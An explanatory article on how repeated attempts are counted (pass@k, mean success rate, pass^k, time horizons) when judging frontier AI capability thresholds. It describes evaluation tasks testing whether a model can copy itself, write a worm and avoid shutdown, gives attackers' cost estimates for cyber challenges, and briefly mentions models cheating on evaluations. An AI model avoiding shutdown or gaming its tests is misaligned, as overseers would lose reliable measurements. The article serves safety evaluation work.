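# Once, on Average or Reliably: How Repeated Attempts Are Counted When Judging AI Capability Thresholds

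## Attempts, success rates and three ways to count them

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or doing AI research without human staff. Many of these tests are sets of tasks, each with a clear criterion for success. A language model's output can vary between attempts at the same task, so a tester who runs it ten times may see three successes and seven failures. The developer must still decide from that record whether the model has the ability, because the safeguards it needs depend on the answer.

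An *attempt* here means one complete, fresh run of a model on a task, which a grader scores as a success or a failure. Other writers call it a run, rollout, trial, sample or epoch. Evaluators count repeated attempts in three main ways. They can credit the model with a task if it succeeded at least once, average its successes over all attempts, or credit it only with tasks on which it succeeded every time. The choice can reverse the verdict on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, even if the model and its test results stay the same.

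### Why one model gives different results on one task

A language model generates text in small units called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one, usually at random. Two attempts at the same task diverge as soon as the draws differ. Some variation remains even when the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the draw is, is zero, because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel processing and the way a server groups requests into batches.

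The differences grow when the model works as an agent, inside a program (a scaffold) that lets it call tools, see the results and act again over many steps. What the model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests check the repair. The study ran each of twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The score from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which of the ten runs was used. A token-by-token comparison showed that pairs of attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different solution strategies.

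A spread of a few points remains even after averaging over 500 tasks. Scores vary much more on a suite of a dozen tasks, and a single task can swing between success and failure. Longer tasks also increase the variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, results varied most on tasks that spanned several applications, where each extra decision gave an early difference another chance to compound. Two models had the same best score from a single run, 0.80, but one model's scores varied so much that its best run was a poor guide to its next.

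### What a capability threshold is, and what it triggers

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a developer judges that a model has reached it. Developers define these thresholds in advance in published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Testing plays a similar role in all of them, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how developers carry out these tests. Developers test whether a model has any of the capabilities named in advance, and use the results to help decide on safeguards and further development.

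Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without countermeasures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Lower "Tracked Capability Levels" cover harm that is significant but not severe. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that it gets a warning before a model can cross a critical level between rounds of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

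A model that reaches a critical level needs two kinds of protection. Security measures protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The recommended security ranges from "level 2+" for misuse risks to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research. Deployment measures include safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. The company must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It releases the model to outsiders only after an internal governance body approves. For the AI research thresholds, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

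All of this depends on judging what the model can do, and the level definitions describe abilities and their effects. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. It reaches the highest level for AI research if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities. The framework does not specify a success rate or a number of attempts.

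A few phrases come close. The level for harmful manipulation requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically", which suggests a recurring effect but gives no figure. "Expected harm", in the misuse levels, is weighted by probability, so a rare success would count in proportion to its chance and its damage. The automation level adds the condition "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs", which would presumably include the cost of failed attempts. These phrases suggest different ways of counting. Google DeepMind also aims to test with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", which leaves open whether the computing budget should go to one long attempt or a hundred short ones.

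Defining a threshold in words is defensible, since severe harm in the world is not a benchmark score and the company acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. But this leaves the choice of counting rule to the people who build a particular test or set its alert threshold, and a reader of the framework cannot tell which rule they chose. The law does not settle the choice either. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but offers little guidance on what those protocols should contain. The paper finds that American standards and guidance are similarly unspecific.

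### The three counts defined

The basic quantity is the success probability *p*, the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds under stated settings, which include the model, its scaffold and tools, its budget and the grader. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that *p* measures difficulty for a particular agent and grader, so another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task. Under fixed settings, *p* is fixed but unknown, and repeated attempts only help to estimate it.

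Success probabilities can differ widely within one test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three example problems printed in the paper.

The three counts follow from *p*:

- The **mean success rate** is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, averaged over tasks. It estimates the average of *p*, and many papers call it pass@1.
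- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. For a single task it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, because the only way to miss is to fail *k* times.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task it equals *p*^*k*.

Both formulas assume independent attempts, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chance of success on another. With *k* = 1, all three counts are equal. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays level and pass^k falls or stays level, sometimes quickly. At *p* = 0.005, a hundred attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success. At *p* = 0.9, which most people would call good performance, the chance of ten successes in a row is only 35%.

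Each count came from a practical need. Programmers can test every candidate program and keep one that works, so they care about the chance that at least one is correct. Chen and colleagues reported that a version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each, and 77.5% when it produced a hundred samples per problem and only one had to be correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which should handle the same request correctly for every customer. In its simulated shop, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Because results vary this much with *k*, a score reported without it is hard to interpret.

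### One record, three verdicts

Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of five tasks and records 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 successes. The last two columns of the table, derived below, give the chance that the model succeeds at least once in five attempts and the chance that it succeeds in all five.

| Task | Successes in 10 attempts | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
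| B | 6 | 60% | 100% | 2% |
| C | 3 | 30% | 92% | 0% |
| D | 1 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 4 | 40% | 68% | 20% |

The model succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, so its mean success rate is 40%. It succeeded at least once on four of the five tasks (80%) and in all ten attempts on one task (20%). Suppose the developer's rule is that a model has the dangerous ability if it can do at least half the tasks. The model meets the rule if one success on a task is enough. It falls short if the developer uses the mean success rate, and further short if a task counts only when all ten attempts succeed.

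This disagreement comes entirely from tasks B, C and D, which the model completes only some of the time. Tasks A and E don't contribute, because a task that the model always or never completes gets the same score under every counting rule. The more tasks like B, C and D a test has, the more the verdict depends on the rule.

### Estimating the counts from a limited number of attempts

An evaluator does not know *p* and has only *n* attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded. The standard estimates for that task are:

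pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Chen and colleagues derived the estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues gave the corresponding one for pass^k. The evaluator applies the formula to each task separately, then averages the results.

Both estimates use every possible group of *k* attempts from the *n* on record. The estimate of pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share in which every attempt succeeded. The attempts in a group are independent, so the chance that all of them failed is exactly (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the expected share of groups with no success is the same. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because it averages out at the true value over many repetitions of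 the whole experiment, although any single estimate may miss.

Running exactly *k* attempts per task and checking whether at least one succeeded would also be unbiased. But each task would give only a yes or no, and the result would vary widely between experiments. To reduce this variation, Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of *k* up to 100.

In the example, ten attempts contain C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five. Task B has only four failures, so every group includes a success and pass@5 is 100%. On task C, 21 groups consist entirely of failures, so pass@5 is 231/252, or 92%. On task D, 126 groups leave out the single success, so pass@5 is 50%. The average of 100%, 100%, 92%, 50% and 0% is 68%. For pass^5, task A scores 100% and task B scores 6/252, about 2%. The other tasks have fewer than five successes and score 0%, so the average is 20%.

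The same formulas show that the half-the-tasks rule is sensitive to *k*. The model's pass@2 is 52%, so a single retry is enough for it to meet the rule. Its pass^2 is 28%.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the pass@k formula requires attempts to be independent draws from the model, and *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*. The same paper objects to using *n* for the number of test cases applied to a single program. A program counts as one attempt no matter how many tests are run on it. Because *k* cannot exceed the number of attempts, ten runs are too few to estimate pass@100 this way. A task with no successes gets an estimate of zero for every *k*, but Milletarì and Kundu note that its true success probability may still be above zero.

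### Two common errors

Whenever success probabilities differ between tasks, putting the overall mean into the formula instead of calculating each task separately makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low for any *k* above 1. In the example, the mean gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.6^5 = 92%, where the correct figure is 68%. This treats every task as having a 40% chance of success, so it overstates the benefit of extra attempts on task A, which needs none, and on task E, where the record gives no sign that they help. The mean gives a pass^5 of 0.4^5, about 1%, where the correct figure is 20%, because it replaces task A's perfect record with the same 40% chance.

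Real results show the same distortion. For one of their agents, DeepSWE-preview on a scaffold called R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a mean success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Putting only the mean into the formulas would have given a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. A published average therefore can't be used to work out what a model could do with several tries, or how dependable it is.

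An evaluator who works task by task can still make the other error, which is to put the observed rate *c*/*n* into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* as if it were the true probability. For task D this gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%, while the unbiased estimate is 50%. The 41% would be correct if *p* were really 10%, but the evaluator does not know *p*, and over repeated experiments this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

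If a task's true *p* is 10% and the ten-attempt experiment is repeated many times, about 35% of the experiments produce no success, 39% produce one and 26% produce two or more. The unbiased estimates from all these experiments average 41%, the true value, while the plug-in estimates average only 35%. A single experiment can still give a plug-in estimate that is too high, such as 67% after two successes. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate's average bias does not fully disappear even when *n* is more than five times *k*. The bias also makes comparisons unfair, since a model can look better merely because its testers ran it more often.

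This happens because the plug-in formula amounts to drawing *k* attempts from the record and putting each one back before the next draw. It can draw the same failure several times, whereas fresh attempts would each have a new chance of success. For pass^k it can draw the same success several times, so the plug-in estimate tends to be too high, as Milletarì and Kundu show. On task B it gives 0.6^5, or 8%, where the unbiased estimate is 2%. A developer who uses this formula would therefore tend to understate what a model can do with retries and overstate how reliable it is. Over the five tasks together, the formula gives 65% instead of 68% for pass@5 and 22% instead of 20% for pass^5, which is a modest error and much smaller than the one from pooling.

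## The view that one success in many attempts is enough

Some evaluators credit a model with a dangerous ability if it succeeds at least once in a stated number of attempts, even if it fails most of the time. One reason is that someone could probably make the rare success frequent fairly easily. Another is that someone who wants the result could keep trying until the model succeeds.

### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

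Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first version of the company's safety framework, applied this view to autonomous capabilities. An appendix described tasks that tested for early signs that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

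Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders. One asked the model to write a worm that spreads through a small network of poorly protected machines, and another to add a feature to Flask, an open-source web framework. To pass at least half of the five tasks, a model has to pass three, so it could meet the threshold with three successes in fifty attempts, a mean success rate of 6%. The policy's main text calls this threshold a "50% aggregate success rate", which a reader could easily take for an average.

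The company justified the one-in-ten rule by saying that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". This fits the policy's definition of the next danger level, ASL-3, which applied to a model if it already had the dangerous abilities or if further work could bring them out for less than 1% of its training cost. Under that definition, an ability that appears in one attempt out of ten should count, provided the cheap improvement works. Milletarì and Kundu make a similar point about agents in general: a gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that the model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently, which can be a reason to train it further. Anthropic offered no evidence in the appendix on how easily such training succeeds.

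The rule depends heavily on this expectation. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of hiring an expert for an eight-hour day. If a model succeeded once in ten attempts, a success could cost up to $10,000, ten times as much as the expert, so the model would be a poor bargain for anyone who had to use it as it stood.

Anthropic gave a different reason for requiring success on only half the tasks: it wanted an early warning, similar to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts better training methods, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model met the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and resume training.

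With this procedure, a false alarm leads to a delay and an investigation, while a missed warning could leave a dangerous model without adequate protection against theft. A lenient pass mark is reasonable because the second error is so much worse. But it means that passing the test is only a warning sign, and the policy explicitly allowed for models that pass without having the dangerous ability.

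Anthropic did not apply the rule to biological weapons. Its example of a model at the lower level, ASL-2, was one that provides weapons information unavailable through a search engine, but "too unreliably to be useful in practice". In this example, a low success rate was a reason for less concern. Treating biological weapons differently is defensible if a would-be weapon maker cannot tell the rare correct answer from the many wrong ones.

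### The price of trying again

The argument from retries holds even if the model doesn't improve. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, makes the argument in terms of money. If each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $100 on average to succeed once. Many attackers can afford that, even though a 1% success rate suggests a weak model. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

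If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds will spend *c*/*p* on average. The attacker always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The expected number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1/*p*.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as "practically solved" when a model has a small chance of success at a manageable cost, and it published two such cases from its own tests of a leading model. In the first, the model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so the average cost per success was $3.81 / 0.017 = $224. In the second, the model had to move between machines in a network and exploit a known vulnerability. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18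 per run, and Irregular gives the cost per success as $965.

These figures are averages, and an attacker with exactly that much money may well fail every time. Spending *c*/*p* pays for 1/*p* attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). For small *p* this is close to 1/e, or 37%, so the expected cost buys at least one success only about 63% of the time. To reach 95%, the attacker needs enough attempts *n* that (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is about 3/*p*. That costs three times the expected amount, or about $670 for the cryptographic challenge and $2,850 for the network one. The attacker would often spend less by stopping after the first success. In the cryptographic case, 41 runs costing $156 are enough about half the time.

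The cost also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failing runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. At least half of the successes must have cost no more than $14.30, twice the average. An attacker who abandoned every run once it had cost $14.30 would keep at least half of the successes and pay at most $14.30 / 0.0208, or about $690, for each, compared with the published $965, which partly reflects the step limit.

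Averaging across tasks can also hide how expensive the hard ones are. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, considers a test in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. At $1 per attempt, a success costs $1.11 on an easy task and $10 on a hard one, but a calculation from the average success rate of 50% gives $2. Repeated attempts use up the easy tasks first and leave the expensive ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent OpenHands completed 59.7% of tasks with one attempt each, at $0.70 per completed task. With up to four attempts it completed 70.0%, at $1.32 per completed task, and each task that the fourth attempt added cost about $10. The dangerous tasks in a test are likely to be among the hard ones, so evaluators should calculate the cost per success, *c*/*p*, for each task separately.

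Each attempt costs money to check as well as to run. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, includes the time a person spends inspecting each result, which at 20 seconds and $50 an hour comes to about 28 cents per attempt. An attacker without an automatic check would have the same kind of expense, and checking a weapon design would take far longer than checking an image.

Irregular sells evaluations and has a commercial interest in a measure that makes low success rates worth studying. Its *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes how OpenAI brought the company in to test that model. However, the formula does not depend on Irregular's authority, because Erol, El and colleagues at Stanford University had already derived the same ratio in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) to compare language models with human experts.

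Irregular also acknowledges limits to its measure. Skilled attackers with their own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and unskilled ones who cannot reproduce the test setup may pay more. Live systems have defences that test environments lack. Prices also fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and the company suggests publishing token counts as well as dollar costs. Better models can lower costs too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more of the challenges in one suite than GPT-5.4 did, and at a lower cost per success. More groups could therefore become able to afford an attack even if the best success rate stayed the same.

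The formula divides by zero if no attempt succeeds. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely sign of a real limit, but asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up. Failure after spending $10,000 on a task is much better evidence of a limit than failure after spending $2.

### The argument premise by premise

The case from retries has five premises:

1. The model has a success probability above zero on a task that represents serious harm.
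2. A failed attempt costs the attacker only the price of the run. It does not alert the victim, close the way in or lead to punishment.
3. The attacker can recognise a success.
4. One success is enough to do the damage.
5. The attacker can afford the attempts, with a margin for bad luck.

If all five premises are true, the model gives the attacker the ability to cause the harm, and a low success rate only makes the harm more expensive to cause. A critic therefore has to reject at least one premise. Irregular applies the argument mainly to attackers with limited resources who go after many targets. It excludes operations against a single sensitive system, where one detected failure can end the attempt.

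Anthropic's argument assumes that a recorded success shows real ability, that a small investment would make such successes common, and that someone, such as a person who had stolen the model's weights, could make that investment. The argument still works if the eventual attacker has only one chance, because by then the model would be reliable. Unlike the argument from retries, it fails if the success rate turns out to be hard to raise.

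### The objection that *k* is arbitrary

If a model has any chance of solving a task, pass@k comes close to 1 when *k* is large enough, and *Beyond Pass@k* objects to the measure on this ground. With unlimited attempts, "at least one success" only separates possible tasks from impossible ones. At any practical *k*, the verdict depends on which *k* the evaluator chose.

Evaluators have chosen very different values of *k*. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list those used in several cyber evaluations: 3 for the benchmark Cybench, 10 in the British and American AI safety institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A task with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a pass@3 of 6% and a pass@30 of 45%.

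The same problem affects discoveries outside the laboratory. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the number of reported software vulnerabilities rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that the rise may reflect more spending on the search, since the programme included up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found some of the same flaws with a similar budget.

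*Beyond Pass@k* proposes replacing *k* with an explicit reliability standard, τ. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks on which the model's success probability is at least τ. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with more of the weight on low values as *k* grows. The average τ under these weights is 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% for ten attempts. Choosing *k* therefore sets a reliability standard without stating it. Cover@τ improves on this by stating the standard, but someone still has to choose τ.

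Defenders of the one-success view can reply that the attacker's budget determines *k*, the number of attempts to count. Wei and colleagues, for example, gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, costing less than $36. The attacker used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. A single attempt succeeded 58% of the time on average, and the best use of the budget raised performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline. Some of the gain arises because the higher figure counts any success within the budget. But the most effective method, which changed the agent's instructions after each failure, also beat plain repetition. A pass@k from identical attempts can therefore understate what an attacker would achieve with the same budget.

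A budget is easy to convert into a number of attempts, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a general method for converting pass@k into results at a given cost. The table below does this for Irregular's two challenges. It treats the published rates as exact, although Irregular does not state how many runs produced them, and a single success in 24 runs would give 4.16%.

| Attacker's budget | Cryptographic challenge | Network challenge |
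|---|---|---|
| $100 | 26 runs, 36% chance of success | 2 runs, 8% |
| $1,000 | 262 runs, 99% | 24 runs, 64% |
| $10,000 | 2,624 runs, over 99.9% | 248 runs, over 99.9% |

An evaluator still has to judge how large the budget should be. One who worries about attackers with $100 would probably consider both challenges out of reach, while one who worries about attackers with $10,000 would consider both solved. Evidence about which attackers exist and what they can spend can inform this choice, but nobody can investigate in the same way whether *k* should be 10 or 30. Irregular considers operations costing $100 or even $1,000 accessible to the attackers it has in mind.

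Wei and colleagues also recommend increasing *k* until the results stop improving. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) offers some support for expecting such a plateau, as it found that, after enough samples, further sampling rarely solved new problems. But results that level off over a few dozen attempts can still improve over thousands. A task with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 3% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. When attempts cost little, setting *k* by the number of attempts the budget allows is safer than stopping when results level off.

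### Lucky guesses and faulty scoring

One success in many attempts may not show any ability. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts per problem, a model without special training in reasoning solved every problem at least once, for a pass@k of 1. Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 guesses 97% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a *k* between 2 and 32 because flawed reasoning eventually produces correct answers.

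Lucky guessing matters less for many dangerous tasks, since nobody produces a working exploit by picking from 30 options. An attacker also has no reason to care whether a break-in was lucky. Luck is a more serious problem for Anthropic's argument, because a lucky guess gives little reason to think that training could make the model succeed regularly.

Scoring errors are a stronger objection to this view. Suppose a model cannot do a task at all, but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its failures. The mean success rate is then 1%, close to the true rate of zero, but the chance of at least one apparent success is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. More attempts make it more likely that a grading error determines the verdict, and the published cost per success would be just as wrong.

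Anthropic's protocol called for a person to read the transcripts and summarise why the model had failed, which guards against overlooking an ability. It used concrete criteria to guard against false successes. For example, the worm had to be still running on a third machine after the evaluator had shut down the first two. A person could also read the transcript of every success, since there would rarely be many under a rule that requires only one success in ten attempts.

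## The view that the average success rate should decide

Evaluators who use the mean success rate don't have to justify a particular number of attempts, as they would if they accepted one success in ten. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task, its expected mean is 30% whether testers run it three times or thirty. Two developers who ran different numbers of attempts can therefore compare their models on the same tasks. METR's widely shared "time horizon", which measures what AI agents can do by how many hours the same work takes humans, is based on average success rates.

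### Fewer attempts, and totals that add up

Estimating the mean also takes less data. One attempt per task is enough for an unbiased estimate, whereas pass@10 and pass^10 require at least ten. With 1,000 attempts, an evaluator can therefore cover 1,000 tasks instead of 100. Covering more tasks usually helps more than repeating the same ones, because tasks differ greatly. In a post on its statistical model, METR (2026) names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its results. This advantage is smaller in practice, since good tasks are expensive to build and evaluators often run out of tasks before they run out of attempts.

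A mean is also less sensitive to grading errors than pass@k or pass^k. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of a perfect model's work, the mean falls to 99%, while pass^10 falls to about 90%.

The strongest argument for using the average success rate concerns harms that add up across attempts. The expected number of successes in *N* attempts is *N* × *p*, where *p* is the average success rate. This holds even if the attempts tend to fail together, whereas the formulas for pass@k and pass^k require independence. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for help with something harmful and 2% of its answers are good enough to use. About 2,000 people then get real help. The chance that at least one person gets it is practically 100%, and the chance that everyone does is practically zero, so neither figure measures the scale of the harm.

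The same applies to automated AI research. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Adams argues that most AI research tasks don't need much reliability, since many experiments fail or find nothing anyway. A company cares about how much useful work it gets in total. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR investigation which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although staff mostly used the models as assistants. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, which can be crossed without any single task succeeding reliably. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks the company has already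 crossed it.

Total output still depends on more than the success rate. Some successes are worth far more than others, and people spend time finding and repairing failures. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. The calculation has four steps:

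1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks under timed conditions. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are none, researchers estimate it.
2. The model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts current results. Each attempt passes or fails. On tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance.
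3. METR fits a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's success rates. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that a large group doesn't dominate.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

The curve has two parameters:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). The curve only describes the decline. One possible explanation for it is a constant risk of failure per unit of task time.

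Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, shows how much the cutoff matters. On the original tasks its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The rest of the curve follows:

| Success rate required | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
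| 10% | about 206 hours |
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |

The 10% and 20% rows are extrapolated rather than measured, because they lie beyond the longest tasks in the suite. But evaluators do use low cutoffs. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends the same general method, plotting average success against difficulty, and gives 10% as an example cutoff. If a developer's threshold were "can do four-hour tasks", Opus 4.5 would exceed it at a 50% cutoff but fall far below it at 80%.

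### Why METR reads the curve at 50%

Most of METR's reasons concern measurement. To locate a horizon at a given success rate, an evaluator needs many tasks on which the model succeeds at about that rate. For a 99% horizon, METR estimates that it would need around 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, and almost none could be broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

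The shape of the curve also supports using the 50% horizon. The curve is steepest at 50%, so an error in the measured success rate changes the horizon least there. On Opus 4.5's curve, an error of one percentage point moves the 50% horizon by about 7% and the 80% horizon by about 11%. Reading the curve at 98% instead of 99% more than triples the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the cutoff affected the trend. Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The choice of cutoff therefore makes little difference to estimates of how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues add that a system that could do month-long tasks even half the time might be able to cause catastrophic harm.

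The two horizons are less independent than these matching trends suggest, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. METR has called the 80% figure something of an afterthought. In one test, METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, claims that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

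Time horizons are also hard to compare across the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

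### The latest values and METR's warnings

In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks. The models hadn't changed, but according to METR (2026) the new tasks raised Opus 4.5's 50% horizon from 289 minutes to 320 and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

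| Model | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 95% interval from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (new tasks, before the March correction) | 5 h 20 min | 95% interval from 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min if METR leaves out tasks that are public |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | in the range METR calls unreliable |
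| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | depends on the treatment of cheating |

The main problem at the top of the range is a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and its analysis suggests that only about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks probably take less time than their labels state, which would inflate the best models' 50% horizons. METR's rough correction is about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

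METR published its next round in November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This round added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

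### Attempts in which the model cheats

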